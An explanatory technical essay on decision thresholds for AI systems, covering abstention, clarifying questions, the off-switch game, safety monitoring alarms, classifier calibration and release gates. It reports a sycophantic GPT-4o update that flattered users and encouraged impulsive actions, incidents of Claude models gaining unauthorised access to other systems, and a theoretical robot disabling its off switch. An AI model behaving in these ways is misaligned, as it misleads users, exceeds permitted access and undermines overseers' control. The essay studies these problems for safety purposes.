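$$2\int_0^c (Y - t)\,dt = 2Yc - c^2 = Y - (Y-c)^2.$$

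Training a confidence report thus amounts to grading the model at every possible target at once.

He and colleagues compared the two methods on all their test questions, applying each target to RLCR's stated confidence afterwards. For a target $t$, they scored a right answer as $1-t$, a wrong one as $-t$ and an abstention as 0. RLCR scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), while direct training on stated targets scored higher with the 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236). RLCR reported confidence only in steps of 0.1, so a developer could not use it to distinguish a target of 0.82 from one of 0.88. Its advantage is that changing the threshold is certain to take effect, without relying on the model to interpret the prompt.

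Chen and Li's Tail-CRC goes further in separating the two tasks, training only for correctness and calibrating a cutoff afterwards.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The simplest approach would be to state the scoring rule in the prompt and let an ordinary model decide when to abstain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 99%. Yet the models barely changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were usually wrong.

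The models did report some uncertainty, and having them refuse whenever their stated confidence fell below the right threshold reduced the losses. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.537 to −0.087. But all ten models stayed below zero, the score for refusing every question, because their stated confidence was too high. The models in this test are no longer among the strongest. Moon reports that four frontier models in the *Nature* paper did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they also scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

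A higher abstention rate can also be misleading. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia questions. One prompt stated Kalai and colleagues' rule, and another added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain".

| Mean abstention rate | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
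| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. That increase alone doesn't show that the models were following the rule, because raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention with the line and slightly reduced it without the line. On an average of 13.5% of questions, a model given the rule alone declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which no fixed estimate of its own accuracy could justify.

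To test whether the models just lacked good estimates of their accuracy, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But raising the threshold changed how often they abstained on their own answers by only about three percentage points.

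Training does not always solve this problem. Moon fine-tuned one model on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold it had not seen in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 90%. The model had learned to abstain in response to particular wording.

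Terven and colleagues found a similar result when they trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning. When they raised the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of trivia questions answered fell by 2.03 percentage points. It fell by 2.23 points in a control whose reward did not depend on the stated threshold, so making the reward depend on the threshold had no measurable effect on how the model responded to it.

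The size of their rewards may be part of the reason. A right answer earned $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention 0, which is He and colleagues' scale with $b$ fixed at 1. When He and colleagues kept that scale throughout training, they too failed to teach a model to distinguish targets. Terven and colleagues also note that if every response in a sampled group is an answer, changing the threshold shifts all the rewards equally, so the change cancels. Such a group can teach the model to prefer right answers to wrong ones, but not when to abstain.

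Raising an external threshold can never let more answers through. Moon applied such a threshold to the models' own estimates of how likely their answers were to be true, after calibrating the estimates on labelled answers. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This method scored clearly higher than the prompt with the "I abstain" line at 0.5, but the difference was small at the two higher thresholds. Moon also calibrated the estimates on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another that included much more obscure facts. At a threshold of 0.75, the system then answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had refused them all.

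## When to ask a clarifying question or defer to a person

A model that is unsure what to do can ask the user instead of guessing or refusing. The break-even confidence from the previous section isn't enough to decide when to ask. A developer can fix the reward for "I don't know" in advance, but the value of a question depends on what the model will do with the answer. Decision theorists in the 1960s called this the value of information.

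Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a calendar. The agent's belief $b$ gives a probability to each thing $\theta$ the user might want, and $U(\theta, a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ if the user wants $\theta$. Acting now is worth the expected payoff of the best action:

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

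If answer $y$ to a question $q$ would change the belief to $b_y$, the value of asking is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b),$$

and the agent should ask if this exceeds the cost of the question.

Suppose a user with two meetings on Thursday writes "cancel my Thursday meeting", and the agent gives one meeting a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Cancelling the right meeting earns a reward of 10, and cancelling the wrong one earns 0. The expected reward is 6 if the agent cancels the more likely meeting now and 10 if it first gets a clear answer, so asking is better when the penalty for asking is less than 4. The table compares this rule, for a question with a penalty of 3, with a rule that asks whenever the best predicted reward is below 7.

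| Payoffs, right / wrong | Act now | Act after the answer | Value of asking | Value rule, cost 3 | "Ask if below 7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 6 | 10 | 4 | ask | ask |
| 110 / 100 | 106 | 110 | 4 | ask | act |
| 5 / 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 | act | ask |

Adding 100 to every payoff leaves the value of asking at 4, but it reverses the decision of the rule with the fixed cutoff. Halving every payoff reduces the value of asking to 2, while the user effort it requires still counts as 3, so the value rule's decision changes from asking to not asking. The value rule therefore requires reward and user effort to be measured in the same unit, but it doesn't depend on where the reward scale has its zero.

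The offset can even depend on what the user wants. If the agent's beliefs are consistent, its possible beliefs after the answer average out to its present belief, so an offset $k(\theta)$ adds the same expected amount before and after the question and cancels out of the value of asking. This cancellation requires the agent to score actions against a description of what the user wants. If it instead uses a reward model to score a reply within the conversation, the question and answer create a new prompt, and comparisons don't determine how the new prompt's offset relates to the old one's. The difference between the two scores would then add an arbitrary number to the value of asking.

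### A common unit for reward and effort

One simple option is to measure losses in units of one error. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies agents that remember their users' preferences, sets the loss from a wrong decision at 1 and states the penalty for asking on the same scale. If users answer wrongly 5% of the time and the penalty for a question is 0.1, asking is better whenever the agent would otherwise be wrong more than 15% of the time. This works only where all errors are about equally bad.

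Utilities learned from comparisons have no fixed unit. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, point out that a developer must therefore define the cost of a message relative to the learned utility. In their example, the cost is a fixed fraction of the absolute utility of the status quo. That solves the problem of scale but makes the zero point matter again, since adding a constant to every utility changes the cost, and a status quo with a utility of zero gives every message a cost of zero. Using a fraction of the utility gap between two outcomes would avoid this. If a question costs 30% of the gap between cancelling the right meeting and the wrong one, halving the payoffs also halves the cost, so an agent that would have asked still asks.

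Comparisons made by users could set the penalty for asking a question. If 73% of users prefer getting the right result immediately to getting the same result after one question, the penalty is about one point on the Bradley–Terry scale. But as with wrong answers in the previous section, this percentage measures how consistently people prefer not to be asked, which may differ from how much they mind being asked.

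### Value rules against uncertainty thresholds

A common alternative is to keep asking until the agent's uncertainty falls below a threshold, but this rule ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two guessing games in which each question subtracts 0.05 from the reward. A correct answer is worth 1 when identifying an animal and 10 when diagnosing a patient. In their animal example, the agent using the value rule stopped after eight questions with the right answer, while the agent using a rule that required 90% confidence asked seventeen. In the medical example, the agent using the confidence rule stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the agent using the value rule asked thirteen and got it right.

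Those are two hand-picked games. Across both games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers compared the total score of the value rule with the best alternative they could find by tuning:

| Cost of a question | Value rule | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (90% confidence) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (90% confidence) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (50% confidence) |
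| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The value rule did well without tuning at the three lower costs but lost at the two higher ones, and at a cost of 0.20 it would have done better to ask nothing. Another table in the paper shows a lead of only 0.26 points at a cost of 0.05, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The agent has to predict how much an answer will help, and if it overestimates this, it keeps asking questions that aren't worth their cost. With GPT-4.1, raising the cost from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the average number of questions per animal only from 11.8 to 11.5.

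Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested a similar method, REVOIR, on simulated cooking tasks in which each simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR generates several possible sets of preferences, simulates the user's answers, and scores the resulting plans against each set. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied about 50%. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1, so the test shows that REVOIR can separate useful questions from useless ones but gives little evidence of how it performs when the penalty is substantial.

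A second test, on ambiguous factual questions, allows a cleaner comparison with thresholds. One alternative used the same beliefs as REVOIR but kept asking until their entropy, a measure of uncertainty, fell below a threshold. Another valued questions by how much they reduced uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, both came close to REVOIR's correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Reasoning models left to decide for themselves asked too few questions, and above a low setting, more reasoning effort led them to ask even fewer.

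REVOIR also adapts when users can correct a mistake afterwards. In the meeting example, suppose asking lowers the reward by 1 and undoing a wrong cancellation lowers it by 2. Asking first is worth 9, while acting is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 8 = 9.2$, so the agent should act and let the user correct any mistake. If undoing the cancellation lowers the reward by 5, acting is worth only 8 and the agent should ask. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct answers, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more.

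*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of a question instead of asking a language model to predict it. During training, the method runs the agent several times from the same point in a conversation, sometimes making it ask a given question first and sometimes letting it carry on. The difference in average task score is the value of that question for that agent. A small network learns to predict this difference, and the finished system asks when the prediction is above zero, meaning that asking is better than carrying on. This threshold needs no calibrated reward level, because a constant added to every task score cancels from the difference. The score must include the user's effort, though, or the system will ask even when the expected gain is tiny.

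With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average in all ten test settings. It succeeded on 63.7% of travel-planning tasks, compared with 49.2% for the best method with a tuned threshold. The trained agent reached 59.5% even without the network that decides when to ask, so most of that difference came from training the agent itself. The users were again simulated.

Huang and colleagues also give an example to show that reducing uncertainty is not always useful. If an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline, asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but cannot change which flight the agent books.

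### The price and value of a question change during a task

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed a detail from each task's instructions and supplied it at a set point while the agent worked. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that never received a missing detail about the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Supplying it 10% of the way through raised this to 78%, but supplying it at 30% raised it only to 50%, and at 70% it no longer helped. Details about which data to use helped somewhat until about halfway. Agents that received them at 90% succeeded less often than agents that never received them (25% against 33%).

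In the formula above, the value of information cannot be negative, because a perfect decision maker can ignore an answer that comes too late. But real agents may try to use a late answer and spoil work they have already done.

When three models, all since replaced by newer ones, could choose whether to ask a clarifying question, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, too late for most information about the goal to help.

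Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else the user is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one busy person. It adds up penalties for delay, for searching for the information elsewhere, for interrupting the person and for the time the person spends answering. Each question can hold up another agent's question, so no ranking that looks at one task at a time is always optimal. It may be better for an agent with other work to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits. In 864 synthetic cases, a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other had a total penalty 18–31% lower on average than three standard rules, and within 0.07% of the optimum. All of this requires expressing the four penalties in the same unit.

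### When people ask

People seem to weigh similar considerations, though only roughly. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (*Act or Clarify?*, 2026) gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When the menu was long, participants more often asked what the customer wanted if they had no clue to the customer's taste. When it was short, they tended to list everything, and uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked.

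In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to act or ask when told, for example, to fetch a pot from a cabinet. A second possible cabinet raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but a third did not raise it further. If the cabinets are equally likely, the third increases the chance of opening the wrong one from a half to two-thirds, so the value of asking should have risen by a third. When a mistake would do much more harm, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, the rating was only 4.5 points higher.

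A model based on expected regret, which equals the value of a perfect answer, fitted the first experiment better than versions that left out uncertainty or cost. The researchers did not extend the model to the second experiment. Listing too many drinks wastes time, while breaking a door may be irreversible, and the researchers see "no obvious common currency" for the two.

### Deferring to someone who can stop the action

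An agent can also announce what it intends to do and wait for a person to allow or stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse this choice for a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what it is. Acting at once is worth $U$ to the person, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational person lets it act when $U$ is positive and switches it off otherwise, so waiting is worth

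$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

Waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if $U$ could be either positive or negative. This is the value of information again, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether $U$ is above zero.

Suppose $U$ is 5 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2.

| | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for the person |
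|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 added to acting only | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 10 added to acting and to switching off | 12 | 10 | 14 |

In the original case, waiting is worth 2 points more than acting. If an offset raises the value of acting but leaves the value of switching off at zero, the robot concludes that no possible outcome is worse than being off. It then gains nothing by waiting, and even the slightest penalty for asking would lead it to act. If the offset applies to both, waiting is again worth 2 points more than acting.

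Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of switching off to zero "without loss of generality". They can do this because a utility function has no natural zero. $U$ then measures how much better or worse acting is than being off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) keeps the same convention.

But this convention doesn't justify using an ordinary reward model's score as $U$. That score may come only from comparisons among actions, in which case a score of zero need not match the value of stopping. A system that hands over to a person when no candidate scores above zero also relies on that match. The value of stopping also varies, since halting a robot in an empty warehouse is harmless but halting a car in the fast lane is not. The developer therefore needs to compare acting with stopping in each kind of situation. Benavoli and colleagues include this comparison by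 learning a separate utility for the status quo, so a constant added to both options cancels out.

A robot that has only a single score for an action has no reason to defer, even if the score's zero is set correctly. If the robot is certain that $U$ is 2, it can learn nothing from a person's decision. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. It never deferred when it used only its best estimate of the utilities, but robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

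The person must also be a good enough judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer a toddler passenger an off switch. They model an imperfect person as allowing the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. With the original values and $\beta = 5$, the person allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12%, and waiting is still worth 2.7. With $\beta = 10$, the person allows them 62% and 27% of the time, and waiting is worth 1.95, slightly less than acting at once.

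Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants would make it defer more, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it would also make the robot less useful. They also note that the game is limited because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about $U$ in some other way might have reason to disable the switch first and learn about $U$ afterwards.

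Penalising the robot for taking up the person's time further weakens its incentive to consult them, and the penalty must again be measured in the same unit as $U$. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise the robot for consulting them. *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), treats permission as a separate constraint. The agent compares asking, helping and acting with staying silent, but it considers only actions that a verified record of the user's consent allows, however high its estimate of $U$.

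## Monitoring alarms and deployment gates

Refusing, asking and deferring are choices within one conversation, but developers also have to monitor the whole system. They choose which of the day's conversations people should inspect, look for signs that quality is falling, and decide whether a new version should replace the current one.

### Three alarm rules

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day, a reward model scores each one, and staff can inspect about 100 of them, or 0.1%. The developer could choose these conversations in three ways:

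- inspect the 100 conversations with the lowest scores each day
- find the score below which 0.1% of conversations fell during a fixed reference month, and inspect every conversation below that cutoff
- recompute the 0.1% cutoff every day from that day's scores

On an ordinary day, each rule selects about 100 conversations. Now suppose a faulty update makes every conversation worse by the same amount. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the rules select these numbers:

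| Drop in every score | Lowest 100 | Cutoff from the reference month | Cutoff recomputed daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 100 | 480 | 100 |
| 1 standard deviation | 100 | 1,830 | 100 |
| 2 standard deviations | 100 | 13,800 | 100 |

In the reference month, the cutoff was 3.09 standard deviations below the mean. If scores drop by one standard deviation, the same cutoff is 2.09 below the new mean, and 18 times as many conversations fall under it. If the cutoff is instead recomputed from the new scores, it drops with them, and the number of alarms stays the same however bad the conversations become.

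Inspecting the lowest-scoring conversations is still a sensible use of limited staff, and it requires only a ranking across conversations. But as in any pooled selection, per-prompt offsets can fill the list with harmless conversations on topics that the reward model happens to score low. Staff may notice a decline if they record how many of the 100 conversations they inspect are unacceptable, but that count cannot exceed 100 and leaves out every conversation they did not inspect. Labelling a small random sample as well would give an estimate of the overall rate of unacceptable conversations that does not depend on the scores.

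A moving reference, such as the previous 30 days, adapts to harmless changes in traffic, so some developers may prefer it, but it also adapts to a slow decline. If scores fall by 0.01 standard deviations a day, the average score in the window is always about 0.155 standard deviations above today's, so the alarm count settles at around 170. With a fixed reference, the count would reach 1,830 after 100 days.

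A rise in alarms can mean that the chatbot got worse, that users started asking different things, or that someone updated the reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models score responses to longer prompts lower, so longer prompts alone could set off the alarm. Rescoring a stored set of old conversations shows whether the reward model has changed. If it has not, running the old and new chatbots on the same prompts separates a change in the chatbot from a change in what users ask.

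An alarm that compares against a fixed reference detects change, so it can miss quality that was already unacceptable. If 5% of conversations in the reference month were harmful, the alarm count will stay normal as long as that rate continues.

A lack of alarms can mean that the monitor has failed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the AI developer's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. With a fixed reference, a count far below the usual 100 is also a warning. With either of the other rules, the developer gets 100 conversations a day even from a broken scorer, as long as it outputs numbers, so the count gives no such warning.

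### When an alarm is worth its cost

A quantile sets the number of alarms on a normal day, but whether a particular alarm is worth raising depends on what the two kinds of error cost. The break-even point follows as it did for refusing harmful requests. If a false alarm costs $a$, a missed harm costs $m$ and a conversation is harmful with probability $p$, the alarm is worth raising when $p\,m > (1-p)\,a$, which means

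$$p > \frac{a}{a+m}.$$

If a false alarm wastes $5 of staff time and a missed harm costs $495, the threshold is 1%. If both errors cost the same, it is 50%.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, but $p$ has to be a calibrated probability. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are too high by 2 on every conversation. A conversation with a 1% chance of harm will appear to have a 6.9% chance, and the developer will raise alarms for conversations whose true chance is about 0.14%. The conversations are still ranked correctly, so a test of ranking would not reveal the error.

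If staff don't have time to review every conversation above the threshold, they should start with those most likely to be harmful, which again requires only a ranking. Calibrated probabilities are still useful because they let the developer estimate how many harmful conversations go unreviewed. If 400 conversations go unreviewed and their average probability of harm is 3%, about 12 are harmful. The developer can use that estimate to decide whether to hire more reviewers.

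### Rare harms

Suppose 0.1% of the chatbot's 100,000 daily conversations are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only 4.3% of its alarms are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, 97.8% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. The daily alarms are worth inspecting if a 1% chance of harm is enough to justify an inspection, but not if the threshold is 10%.

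Moving from the balanced test set to deployment lowers the log-odds of harm by the same constant for every conversation, as long as harmful and harmless conversations look the same in both places. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by 0.90/0.02, or 45. The odds before the alarm are 1 on the test set and 1/999 in deployment, so the constant is the natural logarithm of 999, or about 6.9. A developer who knows the new base rate can make this correction without retraining the classifier. If harm later becomes twice as common, every log-odds should rise by about 0.69.

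Serious incidents can be far rarer than one in a thousand. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

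The cost rule explains why a search like this has two stages. A false alarm in the first stage leads only to one more automated review, so the threshold there can be very low, while a false alarm in the second takes up a person's time, which justifies a higher threshold. But an incident missed in the first stage never reaches the second. Anthropic's earlier, narrower scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four incidents because the search that assembled the transcripts left out a set with internet access.

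### How well calibrated safety classifiers are

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested whether language models that moderate content give trustworthy probabilities. The benchmark combines about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven existing datasets. Each model decides whether to flag an item, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to the option it chose.

All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Their expected calibration error, which groups decisions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.126 to 0.368. The models also differed in the kind of mistakes they made. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. These are small models from 2024, but the newer GPT-5.4-mini, which Hu included for reference, still missed 19% of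 harmful items.

Dividing each model's log-odds by one fitted number, called a temperature, reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu stresses that this does not change which items a model flags, which is true at a threshold of 50% because log-odds of zero remain zero after division. The cost rule often sets a much lower threshold, where the decisions do change. With a temperature of 3, an apparent 0.1% chance of harm becomes 9.1%, enough to raise an alarm at a threshold of 5%.

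A temperature corrects the scale of the log-odds but not a constant error. Llama's log-odds are too high on harmless items, so they also need an offset. The level can depend on arbitrary wording. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the main direction of error reversed in four of twelve tests. A developer who edits a moderator's prompt should therefore refit the threshold.

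Hu also shows that the cheapest moderator depends on how common harm is. Let $\pi$ be the share of harmful items and let a miss cost $\lambda$ times as much as a false alarm. The expected cost per item, measured in false alarms, is

$$(1-\pi)\times\text{false-alarm rate} + \pi\lambda\times\text{miss rate}.$$

Hu concludes that OLMo-2-7B is the best choice when harmful content is rare. The comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing. Applying the formula to Hu's error rates, with 1% of items harmful, gives these costs per 1,000 items:

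| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold from the cost rule | Flag nothing | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 102 | 185 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 100 | 151 | 193 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 638 | 271 |

On these figures, whenever OLMo has a lower expected loss than Qwen, flagging nothing has a lower loss than either. Both models flag far too readily for traffic in which harm is rare, so changing the threshold would help more than switching models. To choose a new threshold, the developer needs probabilities that reflect the real base rate of harm, which a benchmark with half harmful examples does not provide.

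The four dedicated safety classifiers, or guards, that Hu tested had an average calibration error of 0.13 on datasets that did not overlap with their known training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. All four also raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Recalibration won't make a guard detect harms outside its policy.

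A guard can also classify well while giving unreliable probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports this for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest classifiers in its comparison. The paper also counts errors that a model makes with more than 90% confidence. These errors matter most to a developer who sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers, because nobody will check them.

Even a well-calibrated threshold can fail when traffic changes. The base-rate correction works only if harmful conversations change in frequency but not in kind. If users move to new topics, the relation between score and harm can also change, and the developer needs new labels, as with the reward cutoffs moved from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2.

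### Better than the last model, or good enough

Before a release, developers often show people answers from the new model and the current one and ask which they prefer. Suppose the new model wins 60% of these comparisons. The result is compatible with very different rates of unsafe answers:

| | New model's win rate | Unsafe, current model | Unsafe, new model | Verdict at a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
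| Case A | 60% | 0.8% | 0.5% | both pass |
| Case B | 60% | 8% | 6% | both fail |
| Case C | 60% | 0.5% | 3% | only the new model fails |

In case B, the new model may still be wrong, but less so than the old one, like the least dangerous of the three medicine doses in the first section. In case C, the new model has a new fault that affects only 3% of prompts. The fault can lower the win rate by at most three points, so a small improvement in style on the other 97% is enough to hide it.

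Comparing each model only with its predecessor also allows quality to decline slowly, as a moving reference does for alarms. Suppose a developer releases any model that wins at least 48% of comparisons with its predecessor, because 48% is close to a tie. Each release can lower quality by up to 0.08 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. After ten releases that each lower it by that much, the latest model would win only 31% of comparisons with the original.

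### A release test with a confidence bound

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, built a test of whether a model is good enough. *Safe RLHF* limits the mean cost during training but never checks that the finished model meets the limit. Their method, HC-RLHF, adds that check:

1. Set aside some prompts that training will not use.
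2. Train a candidate model on the remaining prompts.
3. Generate responses to the reserved prompts and compute their costs.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's mean cost.
5. Return the candidate if the bound is at or below the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

With $m$ reserved responses, a mean cost of $\bar C$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the bound is

$$U = \bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

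where $t$ is a quantile of Student's t distribution and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of passing a model that exceeds the limit.

The model that Liu, Zheng and Sun trained with a multiplier of 0.4 had a mean cost of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.7. With 4,000 reserved responses and $\delta = 0.1$, such a model would have a bound of −0.24 and would pass a limit of zero. With 1,000 responses, the bound would be +0.10, and the developer would have to withhold the model because there would be too little evidence that it meets the limit, even though its responses are no more harmful. A developer who required only that the model be better than the last one would typically release it in both cases.

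A model trained to meet the limit exactly would often fail the final test, so HC-RLHF trains against a stricter condition. It requires the mean cost plus a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to stay below the limit. The multiple is larger than the one in the final test because training checks the same data repeatedly, so a candidate can meet the condition partly by luck.

Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with *Safe RLHF* by win rate and by whether each method met set limits. In 100 harmlessness comparisons between two models based on Llama 3.2, a language model judge preferred HC-RLHF's response 46 times and *Safe RLHF*'s 29 times, with 25 ties. In a separate experiment, they trained models to meet limits from 0 down to −12 and checked each result on a large test set. HC-RLHF met every limit, while *Safe RLHF* met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. A developer could not have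 learned from the win rate alone which limits either method could meet, though the researchers ran this experiment only once per limit.

They also repeated training 30 times with a smaller model, and all 30 candidates met the limit. This is consistent with the guaranteed failure rate of at most 10%, but every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show the test rejecting a bad one. The guarantee assumes that deployed prompts resemble the reserved ones. "No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, which is reasonable only if the model that stays in service is acceptable.

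The cost model has a more basic weakness. Chittepu and colleagues trained it only on comparisons, without the safety labels that set the zero point in the *Safe RLHF* cost model. Subtracting 5 from every cost would therefore not worsen the fit, and a language model with a mean cost of 3 would then pass a limit of zero. The confidence bound protects against an unlucky sample of prompts, but the developer still needs labelled outcomes to know what behaviour a mean cost of zero allows.

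### Zero failures in 300 trials

A developer can avoid the cost model by having people label the reserved responses as acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose they label 300 responses to randomly chosen prompts and find no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.010.$$

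If a model has no failures in 300 trials, the developer can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 1%. With zero failures, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. A single failure in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the model would fail a deployment gate with a limit of 1%.

A gate that requires 300 trials without a failure, to show that the failure rate is below 1%, often rejects good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. Larger tests reject fewer good models because they can allow a few failures. Stricter limits also require larger tests, since showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A chatbot with 100,000 conversations a day may need a stricter limit because a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures daily.

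Repeated attempts weaken the gate, just as large samples weaken a cutoff in best-of-n. A model with a 1% failure rate passes by luck about 5% of the time. If a developer submits ten such models, each tested on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Reusing the same 300 prompts while fixing the failures they reveal is worse, because the prompts effectively become training data.

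### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Deployment gates can miss sycophancy, as OpenAI's account of a failed release in 2025 shows. On April 24 and 25, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

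The tests before the release had looked good, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company ran automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares groups of users on different versions. The results, which included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, suggested that users liked the new model.

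Some expert testers, however, had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for problems such as hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a launch. It weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

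The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault, because training on users' approval had helped cause it. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. If training makes a model better at winning approval, a test that measures approval will show an improvement whether or not the answers are better.

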